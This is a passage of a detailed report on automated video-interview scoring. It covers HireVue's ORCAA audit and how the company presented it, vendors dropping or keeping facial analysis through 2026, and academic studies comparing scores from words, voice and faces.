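The audit found at least one problem that HireVue might not have found by itself. The software sent recordings with too little content to score, such as very short or inaudible ones, to a human reviewer. This happened to about 5 percent of videos. An analysis prompted by the audit showed that the rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates were more likely to give very short answers such as "I don't know".

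HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers, then let the algorithm score them. This closed the gap in how often the software referred people to a human, but it may not have helped the applicants. A recruiter who saw "I don't know" might have watched the rest of the interview, while an algorithm would probably give the answer a low score. If so, the gap in referrals could become a gap in pass rates. ORCAA published no figures on how the newly scored applicants fared. HireVue was also considering a prompt such as "Could you say more?", which seems better because it would let applicants improve their answers.

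HireVue had compared the scores of native and non-native English speakers, but ORCAA did not report the result, and the company had not yet looked at regional accents. Parker told SHRM that the software did not analyse accent or diction, but it did score a transcript that other software had made from the recording. If that software transcribed an applicant's speech incorrectly, the model would score words the applicant never said. Such errors mattered more after HireVue removed facial analysis, because the score then depended more heavily on the transcript.

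HireVue also found suggestive evidence that some groups of candidates were more likely to abandon an assessment after starting it. Its data could not show who had been put off before they began. A test for adverse impact compares only the people who receive scores, so it would miss anyone who gave up. Zuloaga told Kahn that all of HireVue's data might therefore have a hidden selection bias.

The report also described HireVue's safeguards against bias in more detail than the company's advertising had. HireVue would not release a model if the gap between groups was statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. If the evidence was partial or inconclusive, the company advised clients not to use the assessment to reject people. It left out any variable that correlated strongly with race, gender or age and did little to predict the outcome. A variable that correlated strongly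 with race could therefore stay in the model if it predicted the outcome well, subject to later tests on pass rates.

ORCAA listed many of HireVue's improvements as complete, in progress or planned, but said it had accepted the company's assurances about their status without checking them. The list is a useful record of what HireVue promised, but it is not evidence that HireVue did the work.

### How HireVue presented the result

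ORCAA's main finding was that "The assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." In context, "the assessments" were the pre-built ones for early-career hiring. HireVue's press release changed "The" to "[HireVue]", so the sentence seemed to cover everything the company sold. Zuloaga's post put "HireVue" inside the quotation without brackets.

HireVue did say in the next sentence of the release that ORCAA had audited an assessment for early-career candidates, but it called this "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging example because difficult cases are more informative. The release also left out ORCAA's warning that the audit was not comprehensive.

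Zuloaga told The Markup that ORCAA had asked to focus on one use case, and that ORCAA and HireVue had chosen one with "substantial overlap" with the assessments most candidates took. She may have been right about the overlap. Anyone who signed a legal agreement could read the full report, including its caveats, but most people would have seen only the sentence that HireVue quoted.

Engler accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit and wrote in Fast Company that the company was more interested in "favorable press than legitimate introspection". Parker disputed this and told VentureBeat that he was proud of the outcome. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the AI bias-monitoring company Arthur, called ORCAA's analysis "very thoughtful" but blamed HireVue for turning it into marketing material, which she said undermined the field of auditing. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on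 the audit. The Markup noted that auditors are almost always bound by non-disclosure agreements, so a vendor can describe the findings as it likes and the auditor may be unable to correct it.

The publicity also encouraged readers to connect the audit with the end of facial analysis. HireVue described the removal as a separate matter but announced both in the same release. Someone who skimmed the news could have thought that an independent auditor had examined facial scoring and cleared the company, but ORCAA mentioned the facial features only briefly, as something HireVue was already phasing out.

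### The case for the audit

Kahn defended HireVue. He said the company might have acted partly to limit damage to its reputation, but he thought it seemed sincere and that other businesses should follow its example. He also compared the software with the realistic alternative, a recruiter's hunch, which nobody audits. ORCAA made a similar point about documented models, which outsiders can at least check against their makers' claims.

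No law required HireVue to hire an auditor, and there were good commercial reasons not to. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost work because companies' lawyers feared what she would find. If an auditor finds a problem the company can't fix, the company can no longer say it didn't know. HireVue took that risk, learned about the short answers, and published the report with its limitations. Applicants could learn more about how the assessments worked from ORCAA's eight-page report than from five years of HireVue's advertising.

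The argument is a persuasive defence of hiring an auditor, but it doesn't justify how HireVue used the result. The company's critics had asked whether facial scoring was fair and whether it worked. ORCAA's report dealt with fairness in one kind of assessment, and the only evidence on whether facial scoring worked was HireVue's unpublished numbers.

Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, thought the complaints about how HireVue released the audit reflected a lack of legal standards. He told VentureBeat that an algorithmic audit was whatever the chosen auditor offered, and he suggested that companies should have to disclose audit reports the way listed companies publish their accounts. Parker also said he would welcome a standard that defined what an audit covers. Kahn reported that about one in five HireVue customers were using its automated scoring by then, up from roughly one in seven in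 October 2019, and that Parker expected the share to keep growing.

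## 2021 to 2026: which vendors stopped and which kept analysing faces

HireVue kept scoring some applicants' faces after its January 2021 announcement because it changed older models only when each came up for annual review. In June, Fortune (2021) still described the company as having "begun phasing out" the tool.

### How long the phase-out took

HireVue says it had retired all the models at issue in a lawsuit over biometric data by February 2023 and that no current product contains them, according to Open Class Actions' *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement* (2026). That is almost three years after the company stopped using facial analysis in new models, although a full round of annual reviews should have taken about one year.

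The models' use of voice may explain part of the delay. The lawsuit concerned models that allegedly analysed faces or voices, and HireVue did not begin removing voice features until autumn 2021. HireVue may therefore have retired its last facial model some time before February 2023, but its account gives no separate date.

In a post dated 30 September 2021, HireVue announced that new models would leave out "speech inputs" such as tone and pauses, and that it would remove them from older models at review. It also wrote that its AI "only scores what is said by the candidate". That can't have been true of every model on that date, since some older ones still contained speech inputs. An applicant in 2022 could not know which kind of model would score the interview unless the employer knew and explained it.

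HireVue's help pages were also out of date. On one page, HireVue told employers that it considered "voice tone, facial expressions, eye movements, and speech rates". That page was still online in February 2026, three years after the last such model was retired. On the rewritten version, HireVue states that it scores only language, but the sentence before still says it looks at what candidates say "and how they say it". An employer who used the older page in 2026 to describe the software to applicants would have misinformed them.

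In its September 2021 post, HireVue also reported that its models' power to predict competencies had improved by almost 40 percent. It credited better language software and a new transcription service, Rev.ai, whose error rates were below 10 percent, compared with the 20 to 25 percent that had been normal a few years earlier. If "power" means correlation, a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would be an improvement of about that size. But HireVue measured how closely the models agreed with trained evaluators, not how accurate employers' forecasts were.

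HireVue had also changed what its models predicted. Its older custom assessments learned from an employer's own results, such as sales or annual reviews. For the newer competency models, according to an undated help page, trained analysts rated several thousand answers to a question, and HireVue fitted the model to their ratings. This gives HireVue far more data per model than one employer's staff could supply, and it avoids copying that employer's past hiring. But it adds the assumption that the analysts' ratings predict job performance.

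### What HireVue scores in 2026

In its 2026 guide for corporate buyers, HireVue states that none of its products uses facial expression or emotion analysis. An AI-scored interview goes through three steps:

1. Rev.ai's software, running on HireVue's own servers, turns the applicant's speech into text.
2. A language model turns the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. HireVue adapted the model from RoBERTa using more than 1.5 million interview transcripts, and has 19 versions, one for each competency.
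3. A regression model converts the numbers into a rating on a scale from novice to expert. Each level has a written description of the behaviour that earns it.

An applicant's voice still affects the result through the transcript. HireVue says Rev.ai's average error rate in English is below 10 percent. At 8 percent, a two-minute answer of 250 words would contain 20 wrong words, and the rate for some speakers can be much higher than the average. The undated help page lists a "very strong accent" among the common causes of transcripts too poor to score. In those cases the software returns an error, and the employer has to watch the recording or ask the applicant to try again.

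HireVue's newer AI Interviewer, which holds a conversation with the applicant, also scores the voice directly when it includes an optional English test of fluency and pronunciation. This has a clearer purpose than scoring pauses did if the job involves talking to English-speaking customers. It also brings accent back into the assessment, so a vendor would need to show that the test measures how easily listeners understand an applicant rather than how closely the applicant sounds like a native speaker.

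Automated trait scoring continued throughout. HireVue's October 2021 white paper described interview models that used only applicants' words to score dependability, composure, compassion and willingness to learn. HireVue typically measured each trait with one question. For dependability, it asked applicants to describe a time when other priorities made it hard to keep a commitment, and the software estimated their dependability from that one answer. HireVue used games to measure the "Big Five", the broad personality dimensions that many psychologists use.

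An applicant's words are better evidence than a lowered brow, because they can describe something the applicant did, which is what a trained interviewer would listen for, and because an employer can read the transcript and disagree with the rating. The rating can still be wrong if a dependable person tells the story badly or an undependable one invents a good one. Merve Hickok, an AI ethics specialist, told SHRM in 2021 that it was "flawed" to assume that intonation or word choice had a credible causal link with success at work. Her criticism seems too sweeping for software that scores the content of an answer, since human interviewers rely on content too.

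On its current science page, *Better hiring science means better hiring results*, HireVue sums up its policy as "AI Informs. Humans decide." The undated help page describes a less careful practice, in which customers often used "automated actions to advance or reject candidates" based on colour-coded scores. Each score is a percentile among everyone who has applied for the position, and by default the software colours the bottom third red, the middle third yellow and the top third green.

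Ranking by percentile puts a third of applicants in the red band however good they are. If 300 people apply and all could do the job well, about 100 are still red, and an employer that has switched on automatic rejection will turn them down without anyone watching their recordings. Employers can change the bands, and HireVue's newer scales describe levels of behaviour, but the software still sorts applicants into tiers and ranks them, according to a December 2025 HireVue product summary.

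Applicants now have one protection they lacked in 2019. According to the 2026 guide, HireVue shows them a consent statement before any AI-scored assessment, and those who refuse complete the same interview, which a recruiter rates on the same scale. This helps only if the recruiter gives those recordings the same attention, which depends on the employer.

### Microsoft and the suppliers

Raghavan and colleagues found in 2019 that some interview vendors bought their facial analysis from other companies. A supplier's decision could therefore affect products whose makers had announced nothing. Microsoft was the largest supplier to withdraw. On 21 June 2022 it stopped offering new customers the emotion recognition features of its Face API, an online service that other companies' software used to analyse pictures of faces. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using those features.

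Microsoft gave its reasons in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. Researchers inside and outside the company had raised concerns about privacy and the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions". They also found that the link between expression and feeling did not generalise "across use cases, regions, and demographics". The company worried that customers could use predictions of sensitive attributes to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services.

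Microsoft's reasons go further than HireVue's. HireVue had said that facial data added little to what it could already predict from words, so the data might still have meant something. Microsoft doubted that software could infer feelings from faces in general, a view close to what Barrett and colleagues had concluded three years earlier. The Face API was also one of the two programs in Rhue's study of racial bias, which Microsoft did not mention in its announcement.

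Microsoft also withdrew features that guessed age, gender, hair, make-up and whether the person was smiling. Withdrawing smile detection was strict, because a smile is a visible movement that software can detect without any theory of emotion. But customers who ask for a smile score usually want to infer something else about the person, and Microsoft could not have controlled what they inferred.

Fortune (2022) reported that, after the withdrawal, Microsoft kept the technology for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes objects to people with impaired sight. It also kept face detection generally available, including head position and the location of points on the face. An interview vendor could build its own smile detector by measuring how far the points at the corners of the mouth rise.

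SiliconANGLE (2022) reported the decision alongside Amazon's and Meta's cutbacks in facial recognition. Those two companies were mainly retreating from identifying people, so their decisions are weak evidence about demand for software that judges expressions. That year Zoom was considering "emotion AI" for its video calls, and the campaign group Fight for the Future was urging it not to.

### Other interview vendors

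Interviewer.AI, a Singapore company, still offers to score applicants' faces. Its *Privacy Policy* lists "positive attitude", based on the face and voice, and "sociability", based on body language, as optional scores that need a separate legal review and the applicant's explicit consent. Employers can choose a mode that scores only the transcript. According to the policy, they can also opt out of visual and facial analysis in their settings, which suggests that these features are on by default.

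The policy rules out emotion recognition in any configuration, citing the workplace ban that took effect in February 2025. The company's help page for recruiters and candidates conflicts with this. In *Deep AI Score Breakdown*, Harper explains that the sociability score includes "Emotion", which "focuses on facial expressions and emotional openness", and tells applicants they don't need to over-smile. The professionalism score covers dress, grooming, eye contact, posture and hand gestures. Either the help page is out of date or the company still scores emotion under another description, and applicants can't tell which from reading both documents.

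Interviewer.AI defends its method as more transparent than a single opaque model. According to the company's *Explainable AI*, separate programs each measure one observable feature, such as eye contact or emotional state, and the company combines the results using rules from workplace psychology. An employer can at least see which feature lowered a score. The company reports average accuracy of 85 to 90 percent for its features and requires at least 70 percent.

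Those figures cover detection only, and detection errors accumulate. If a score combines five features, each detected correctly 85 percent of the time, and the errors are unrelated, the software will get all five right for only 44 percent of applicants. At the minimum accuracy of 70 percent, it will do so for 17 percent.

On the same page, Interviewer.AI answers a question that assumes an audit found bias in HireVue's model and forced the company to shut it down. Interviewer.AI doesn't correct this, although HireVue had decided to drop the feature before ORCAA's audit began. The mistake is convenient for a competitor because it implies that a less biased face scorer would have been acceptable.

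In an undated listing on Microsoft's software marketplace, Talview claimed that its Behavioral Insights product could "gauge emotions" and build a "foolproof behavioral profile" of an applicant. The company now sells an AI interviewer called Ivy, but it is unclear whether Ivy scores what the camera sees. Talview's *Candidate FAQs Ivy Interviews* tells applicants that Ivy evaluates "non-verbal cues, such as body language" and needs the camera to do so. Talview's *Meet Ivy*, written for employers, describes scores based on the employer's own criteria, with a transcript and evidence for each rating, and does not mention visual cues.

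Retorio, a German company, kept facial analysis but moved its main business from hiring to coaching. Its software gives employees feedback on how friendly or serious they seem as they practise with simulated customers. Retorio argues in *The AI Act* that it does not recognise emotions and "only checks facial expressions, such as a smile". It relies on a passage in the European law that exempts the mere detection of obvious expressions. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the law treats emotion inference more strictly partly because expressions vary across cultures and situations.

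Retorio's distinction makes sense for coaching, because a sales trainee who never smiles at customers may want to know that, whatever the trainee feels. In hiring, an employer would still need to know whether the smile reflects a lasting trait. In 2026 Retorio still described its coaching metrics in terms of the Big Five personality traits. On its page about the law, Retorio says that customers use the platform only for training, but further down it describes how it helps recruiters select applicants from videos. Its current practice in hiring is therefore uncertain.

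Other vendors advertise the absence of facial analysis. myInterview ranks applicants on what they say "and not how they look when they say it", and presents this as a way to encourage diversity. It still profiles their personality with a model based on the Big Five, and gives no date for any change in its method. Its *AI Screening Explained* notes that some competing tools try to detect confidence or empathy from tone and "microexpressions", very brief facial movements.

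By 2026, seven years after the Barrett review, some vendors were using its main objection as a selling point. When VidCruiter launched interview scoring that year, it said it had deliberately left out biometric signals "because fairness and scientific validity demand it". Vervoe, another hiring software company, explained in *Why facial analysis in hiring is wrong* that it rejected the technology because the software detects movements fairly well but can be imprecise about what they mean.

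| Company | What it has claimed to assess | Facial analysis by 2026 | Reason given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HireVue | facial movements, voice, words | none: new models from early 2020, all models by February 2023 | little added predictive value; public concern | HireVue, Open Class Actions |
| Interviewer.AI | expressions, eye contact, dress, voice, words | optional, with consent | lets employers switch it off to comply with the law | *Privacy Policy*, Harper |
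| Talview | emotions, tone, body language, words | unclear | none | Talview, Talview |
| Retorio | smiles and other expressions, personality | kept for coaching; unclear for hiring | says that detecting a smile is not recognising an emotion | Retorio |
| myInterview | personality, from words | says it ignores looks; gives no date | fairness and diversity | myInterview |
| VidCruiter | words | not in the scoring it launched in 2026 | fairness and scientific validity | VidCruiter |
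| Microsoft (supplier) | emotion, smiles, age, gender | withdrawn between June 2022 and June 2023, except for accessibility | no agreed definition of emotion; weak link between face and feeling | Microsoft |

HireVue's statement about its current products also applies to its customers in Japan, for whom it once built a separate model. It is unclear whether vendors based in South Korea and Japan still score faces.

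### AI interviewers and the camera

In 2025 and 2026 vendors were selling AI interviewers built on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text and able to hold a conversation. These interviewers ask follow-up questions based on what the applicant has just said. Some speak through an animated face, as Talview advertises for its interviewer, Ivy.

HireVue divides the work among several programs. One turns the job description into questions, a second conducts the interview, a third scores the answers against written descriptions of behaviour, and a fourth checks that the others follow the rules. OpenAI's models write the questions, talk to the applicant and summarise the interview. Speech software from ElevenLabs transcribes it.

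Follow-up questions can draw out an applicant who gives a short answer, but scores are harder to compare when only some applicants get a helpful prompt. HireVue says it tests whether its conversations are consistent. Talview promises to apply the same criteria to every candidate, but that doesn't guarantee everyone the same chance to meet them.

Several of these systems score only text. Interviewer.AI has a mode in which an avatar asks the questions and the software evaluates only the transcript. The consulting firm McKinsey uses a chatbot interview that collects applicants' written replies and assesses whether they meet the criteria for the role. The vendor Hyring tells applicants in *How AI Scores Your Interview* that smiling will not raise their score and that "reputable platforms moved away from scoring expressions years ago". HireVue did, but Interviewer.AI still sells expression scoring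 as an option, and Talview tells applicants that body language counts.

When vendors score only an applicant's words, employers have a different reason to watch the face, because the applicant can read out an answer written by a chatbot. In its avatar mode, Interviewer.AI keeps the video for audits and "platform integrity" but doesn't use it in the score. HireVue offers fraud-detection signals that flag suspicious activity for a recruiter to review, and says that no single signal is automatic proof of cheating. Its science page doesn't specify whether those signals come from the camera. Talview sells an AI supervisor for exams alongside Ivy, with checks from two cameras, according to its *Speed up hiring and secure exams with agentic AI interviewing and proctoring*. But Talview's advice to Ivy applicants lists facial recognition information, screen activity and behavioural cues together as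 data needed for the interview evaluation, so it doesn't clearly separate supervising from scoring.

Software that looks for cheating can repeat the mistake of facial scoring, because an applicant who keeps glancing sideways may be reading from a second screen, thinking, or managing a condition that affects eye movement. Suppose that in a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 100 are reading out prepared answers and the software flags 80 of them. If it also flags a tenth of the 900 honest applicants, 90 of the 170 people flagged have done nothing wrong. An employer that rejects flagged applicants without watching their recordings is again turning people down because of how their eyes moved, even if the interview score comes only from the transcript.

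## 2021 to 2026: independent tests of video scoring

From 2021, university researchers published tests of software much like HireVue's. Nearly all used mock interviews and, like the earlier academic studies, compared the scores with raters' opinions instead of job performance.

### Personality scores from mock interviews

*Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021) tested whether software could score the Big Five traits from recorded answers. The US National Science Foundation funded the study. The researchers collected 1,073 usable interviews from one sample of 324 online workers and two samples of 432 and 317 students. Each sample answered different questions. Software measured the words, the voice, 19 facial action units and the position of the head. Because of the Barrett review, the researchers used the raw movements without translating them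 into emotions.

Researchers trained one set of models to match each person's own answers to a personality questionnaire and another to match ratings by psychology students, at least three of whom watched each recorded interview. For people whose data was not used in training, the models' scores correlated with the students' ratings at 0.41 on average, but with people's own answers at only 0.10. On a different sample with different questions, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.07.

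The software had learned to predict the raters' impressions of people's personalities. Those impressions have some value, since raters may see things that people hide from themselves. But the raters and the people they rated agreed least about conscientiousness, with an average correlation of 0.09. Conscientiousness predicts performance in a wide range of jobs and is close to the dependability that HireVue scores.

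Accuracy varied a great deal by trait. To check reliability, 99 students recorded the same interview twice, about 16 days apart on average.

| Trait | Correlation with raters' opinions | Correlation between first and second interview | Share of the model's weight on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.65 | 0.70 | 34% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.65 | 54% |
| Openness | 0.35 | 0.52 | 87% |
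| Agreeableness | 0.34 | 0.43 | 87% |
| Emotional stability | 0.27 | 0.23 | 80% |

Emotional stability had the worst results, and HireVue's reports to employers had rated "personal stability" in 2019. With a reliability of 0.23, the emotional stability scores could not correlate with any outcome above 0.48, and the real correlation would be far lower. The models trained on people's own answers gave steadier emotional stability scores from one interview to the next, with a reliability of 0.76, but in new samples those scores correlated with people's answers at about 0.10.

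The face and head carried 28 percent of the weight for extraversion and 9 percent for conscientiousness. The extraversion figure is close to the 29 percent that HireVue's chief psychologist had said the face could contribute to a score. All three extraversion models gave higher scores to people who said more, spoke louder and faster, and varied how strongly they smiled, which are plausible signs of a sociable person.

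The weights varied between samples, though. Words carried 17.5 percent of the weight in one sample's extraversion model and 60 percent in another's, yet both models matched the raters well. Hickman and colleagues did not refit the models without the facial data, so the weights cannot show how much that data added to the words.

Vendors often let employers write their own interview questions, so it matters how well the scoring works on new ones. Extraversion scores held up on new questions, but agreeableness scores from the two samples where they had worked best fell from above 0.40 to 0.28. The researchers thought that letting clients change the questions "may be justifiable", but wanted more evidence before anyone relied on it.

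The closest measure to a real outcome was the students' self-reported grades and test scores. The models explained about 6 percent of the variance in high school grades in one student sample, but only 1 or 2 percent in college grades, too little to distinguish from chance. In Virginia Tech's *AI algorithms can add objectivity in assessing job applicants*, Hickman has since called automated interviews "potentially" an objective and consistent way to evaluate candidates. The paper is more cautious and states that employers need evidence on outcomes such as job performance and staff turnover to justify using automated interviews.

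### What video added to words

Another study by some of the same researchers made the comparison that HireVue had kept private. For *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2021), Booth, Hickman and colleagues collected 4,255 videos from 733 people, mostly university students, who answered six questions for an imaginary job as a team leader. At least three trained research assistants rated each person on whether they would recommend hiring the person and whether they expected the person to do the job well. The National Science Foundation paid for this study too.

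To make the test fair, the researchers selected 262 men and 262 women whose ratings were nearly identical on average. They trained separate models on the words, the voice, the video (20 facial action units plus face and body movement), and all three together. They repeated this 100 times with different random splits of the data, each time picking the top-scoring 10 percent as if to advance them to the next round.

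| Average over 100 runs | Words | Voice | Video | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the raters' hiring scores | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Correlation for women minus correlation for men | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Ratio of pass rates between the sexes | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| How well the same data reveal a person's sex (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

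Adding voice and video to the words raised the correlation from 0.45 to 0.46, less than one percentage point of variance explained. It also lowered the ratio of pass rates between the sexes from 0.87 to 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold. Selecting on the raters' scores would have passed men and women at the same rate. Scoring on video alone was the least accurate and the least fair, with one sex passing about half as often as the other.

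Chen and colleagues had reached much the same result in 2017 with different people and different software. In both studies the raters could see the applicants' faces, which should have given the video an advantage.

The ratios varied by about 0.10 from run to run. Even the words-only model fell below four-fifths in 30 of the 100 runs, so an employer that tests a model once could pass or fail by luck.

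Booth and colleagues also tried two repairs. The first adjusted every feature separately for men and women. This did little to improve the combined model, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans employers from adjusting test scores by group. The second removed features, ten at a time, until the software could no longer predict a person's sex. That brought the combined model's ratio back to 0.87 and closed the accuracy gap between the sexes, but the correlation with the raters fell to 0.38. Virtually none of the 250 video features survived, so a vendor that did the same would have ended up with a product that did not score faces.

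The group's other paper that year, *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (2021), shows that a model can be about equally accurate for women and men and still select them at different rates. The study used mock interviews with 511 college students, who probably overlap with the first group of participants. A model that used words, voice and video matched the raters' hiring scores about equally well for women (0.43) and men (0.44). Yet it put about 11 percent of the women and 8 percent of the men in its top tenth, so the men's rate was 0.70 times the women's. Under the raters' scores, the rates were equal. The raters had scored the women slightly higher on average, by 0.11 standard deviations, and the model widened that gap to 0.37.

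All these models were trained on people's opinions. Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025), in *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?*, trained software to predict general mental ability and verbal ability as well as how clever people seemed. Words predicted them best, and neither voice nor nonverbal behaviour added anything. The researchers concluded that software should assess cognitive ability only from what people say. Mental ability is different from job performance, but it is one of the better predictors of it. The result also agrees with what HireVue reported about its own models.

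### HireVue's published evidence on words

The best evidence on real jobs comes from HireVue itself. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, 2024) describes the words-only models that replaced the older ones. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue, and the fifth was at Utah State University. The peer-reviewed *Journal of Applied Psychology* published the paper.

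HireVue hired 30 people to rate real applicants' answers on 15 competencies, such as adaptability and composure. The raters trained for each competency separately, and each rated about 2,500 answers on average. The models' scores correlated with the averaged ratings at 0.66. When applicants took two interviews covering the same competency, about six weeks apart on average, their two scores correlated at 0.72. Many of these applicants had not got the job the first time.

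Scores for different competencies correlated at 0.58 on average, and the communication score correlated with the others at 0.74. Someone who speaks clearly probably does well on all of them, so an employer that sees a low composure score may mistake poor storytelling for a lack of composure.

HireVue tested its scores against job performance using 1,124 people at five employers, none of whom had been in the training data. At a healthcare company, 259 call centre staff recorded interviews, and HireVue compared their scores with customers' satisfaction ratings. At a manufacturer, supervisors rated maintenance workers on a three-point scale after three months. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.27 and averaged 0.24, so the scores explained about 6 percent of the variance in performance.

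Liff and colleagues compared this correlation of 0.24 with 0.32, the average Sackett and colleagues found in 2022 across 105 results for structured interviews with human raters. The software did somewhat worse than people but was much cheaper. HireVue calculated that an employer screening 25,000 applicants a year would save 12,500 hours of watching interviews. The 0.24 is just below the range of 0.25 to 0.49 in HireVue's 2021 white paper, although the white paper may have used different outcomes or statistical corrections. If half of all applicants would succeed in a job and an employer hired the top-scoring tenth, a correlation of 0.24 would mean that about 67 percent of those hired would succeed.

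This is respectable evidence, and far more than HireVue had published when it was selling facial analysis. Its main weaknesses are that HireVue supplied the data and that only five employers were included, so outsiders can't tell whether other clients' results were as good.

The study also measured gaps between groups by sex, race and age. The largest gap in the training sample was 0.14 standard deviations, which the study called minimal. A gap of that size has more effect when the employer rejects more people. If half of the higher-scoring group passes, the lower-scoring group's pass rate is 0.89 times as high. If only a tenth passes, the ratio is 0.78, just under four-fifths.

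HireVue did not have applicants' self-reported race, sex and age for this part of the work, so it estimated them with software that analyzed a still image from each video. The software identified race correctly 87 percent of the time. Wrong labels mix the groups, which tends to make gaps between them look smaller than they are. HireVue had stopped scoring faces by then, but it was still classifying them to check for bias.

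Liff and colleagues deliberately left out voice and facial data. They cited the larger group gaps that Booth and colleagues had found, the poorer accuracy of some face software on darker skin, and applicants' dislike of such software. They wrote that a substantial body of evidence on added validity and group differences must exist "before they are used in a selection context". One co-author, Nathan Mondragon, had explained HireVue's facial scoring to The Washington Post in 2019, when the company had published no such evidence.

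### Newer software and the limits of prediction

Software that infers personality from video has improved, and some recent results support analysing the face. *EMMR* (2026) measured a language model's average squared error in scoring personality on two collections of recordings. Given only the transcripts, the model had an error of 0.29 on one collection and 0.32 on the other. Adding a written description of the emotional cues in the video reduced the error to 0.24 and 0.15. Raw video without the transcripts produced much larger errors.

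The second improvement halves the error, a much larger gain than Booth and colleagues found. This suggests that faces carry some information about how people score on personality measures. But the method depends on software inferring emotions from faces, the step the Barrett review found weakest. The method may still help because the same facial cues influence whoever assigns the scores.

*LLM-based Multimodal Personality Recognition via Facial Action Unit-Text Semantic Fusion* (2026) argues for using facial action units. People hold their faces fairly still in interviews, so the researchers expect small muscle movements to reveal more than the image as a whole. They also cite a market estimate that recorded interviews processed each year rose from 26 million in 2022 to over 40 million in 2024, so the question of whether video scoring works affects many more people than it did when HireVue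 was scoring faces.

*Better job application systems* (2025) addresses applicants' ability to fake the cues, a problem the other papers leave aside. It calls for software that relies on behaviour that is hard to fake and learns from validated measurements instead of opinions. It describes a prototype that estimated general mental ability from interview recordings. Smiling does not meet the first requirement, since applicants such as Nicolette Vartuli can smile on purpose.

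Better prediction would not settle whether an employer should use a score. Suppose a program could accurately predict from graduates' photographs what they would earn ten years later. One possible reason is that employers pay more to people who look a certain way. If so, the program would be accurate because of that prejudice, and an employer that used it to hire would repeat the prejudice without ever mentioning race, sex or looks.

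Booth and colleagues give a milder example, in which a warehouse wants people who can lift heavy boxes. A model given applicants' sex will learn to favor men, since men are stronger on average. If the vendor removes sex but leaves in a measure of strength, the model will still favor men. Under Title VII, the employer may defend this by showing that the job requires strength. That defense would be much harder for an employer that ranks phone agents by their smiles, even if smiling predicted their reviews.

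### A headscarf and a bookshelf

Journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting, a German public broadcaster, tested Retorio's software, which scored the Big Five traits from video, without access to the company's data. They had an actress appear in front of the software and changed how she looked. According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, glasses lowered her conscientiousness score and a headscarf greatly lowered her neuroticism score. Other changes of clothes and hair also produced quite different results, as did a bookshelf in the background.

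The actress's scores changed when she put on a pair of glasses, though her personality cannot have. One actress is too few to estimate how much accessories change scores in general, but she is enough to show that they can. She scored as less neurotic in a headscarf, which most employers would prefer, so the test does not show that the software penalized women who wear headscarves.

Retorio replied, "Just like in a normal job interview, these factors are taken into account." That is probably true of many interviewers, but in saying so Retorio gave up the main argument for buying the software, that it would ignore the things that distract people.

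Retorio says on its *Culture assessment* page that its results include only factors within the applicant's control. It reports testing its models on FairFace, a set of images of about 100,000 people, and finding that they assess applicants regardless of skin colour, gender or age. Such a test compares averages across groups, so a model could pass it even if a bookshelf raised everyone's score, and applicants without a bookshelf would still be at a disadvantage. Applicants can control what they wear, but clothing can be religious, and the definition of discrimination that Retorio quotes on the same page lists religion among the protected characteristics.

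### The Landers and DCI audits

After ORCAA, HireVue commissioned two more outside reviews. In one, Richard Landers, a psychologist who runs Landers Workforce Science, examined whether the company followed the standards of workplace psychology. He interviewed HireVue's scientists and read close to 1,000 pages of documents. HireVue (2021) announced in April of that year that he had concluded the company "reaches or exceeds industry standards" for building important tests, and had found no weakness that critically undermined its approach.

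He was best placed to judge procedure. He praised the way HireVue analysed a job before choosing what to assess, which he said produced trustworthy content-related evidence. Such evidence concerns whether the questions resemble the work, not whether people with high scores do it better. When the audit came out, HireVue was still using older models that analysed facial features, but it did not mention them in its announcement.

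In January 2023, HireVue (2023) said it had hired DCI Consulting Group, a Washington firm that advises employers on discrimination law, for a second, narrower review to test its algorithms for bias by race, by sex and by the two combined. The audit followed the proposed rules for New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools. It covered competency models and games across several job levels, and HireVue promised to publish the results on its website.

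An audit under those rules compares how groups score. It leaves out disability and age, and it does not test whether the scores predict anything. The New York law puts the duty to audit on employers. When HireVue announced the work, it reasonably argued that vendors should share that duty and that everyone should use the same criteria. A vendor can test a model on far more applicants than any one employer has.

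HireVue's customers had paid for facial analysis because they believed it improved their forecasts. Neither Landers nor DCI set out to test whether it did, and ORCAA had not either.

### What a sound check needs

The outcome has to be job performance. Sales, customer ratings or error counts are better measures than a supervisor's general impression, which an employee's smile may influence. If a supervisor's rating is the only measure available, the supervisor should not have seen the video score.

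A test of video scoring should use new applicants whose data was not used to build the model. In the cleanest method, the software scores everyone, the employer hides the scores from recruiters and hires as usual, and someone compares the scores with job performance a year later. If recruiters see the scores, low scorers don't get hired, so their performance can't be measured.

The vendor must also run a words-only model on the same recordings to find how much the face adds to the prediction (its incremental validity). It should then report both accuracy and pass rates separately for each group. If a score correlates with performance at 0.30 among sighted applicants and 0.10 among blind applicants, a study needs about 360 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few employers could find 360 blind applicants, so vendors would have to pool data from many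 clients.

The studies so far each meet some of these conditions.

| Source | Job performance as the outcome | Tested on new people | Compared with words alone | Results by group | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hickman and colleagues | no, raters' opinions and grades | yes | no | no | 1,073 |
| Booth and colleagues | no, raters' opinions | yes | yes | men and women | 524 |
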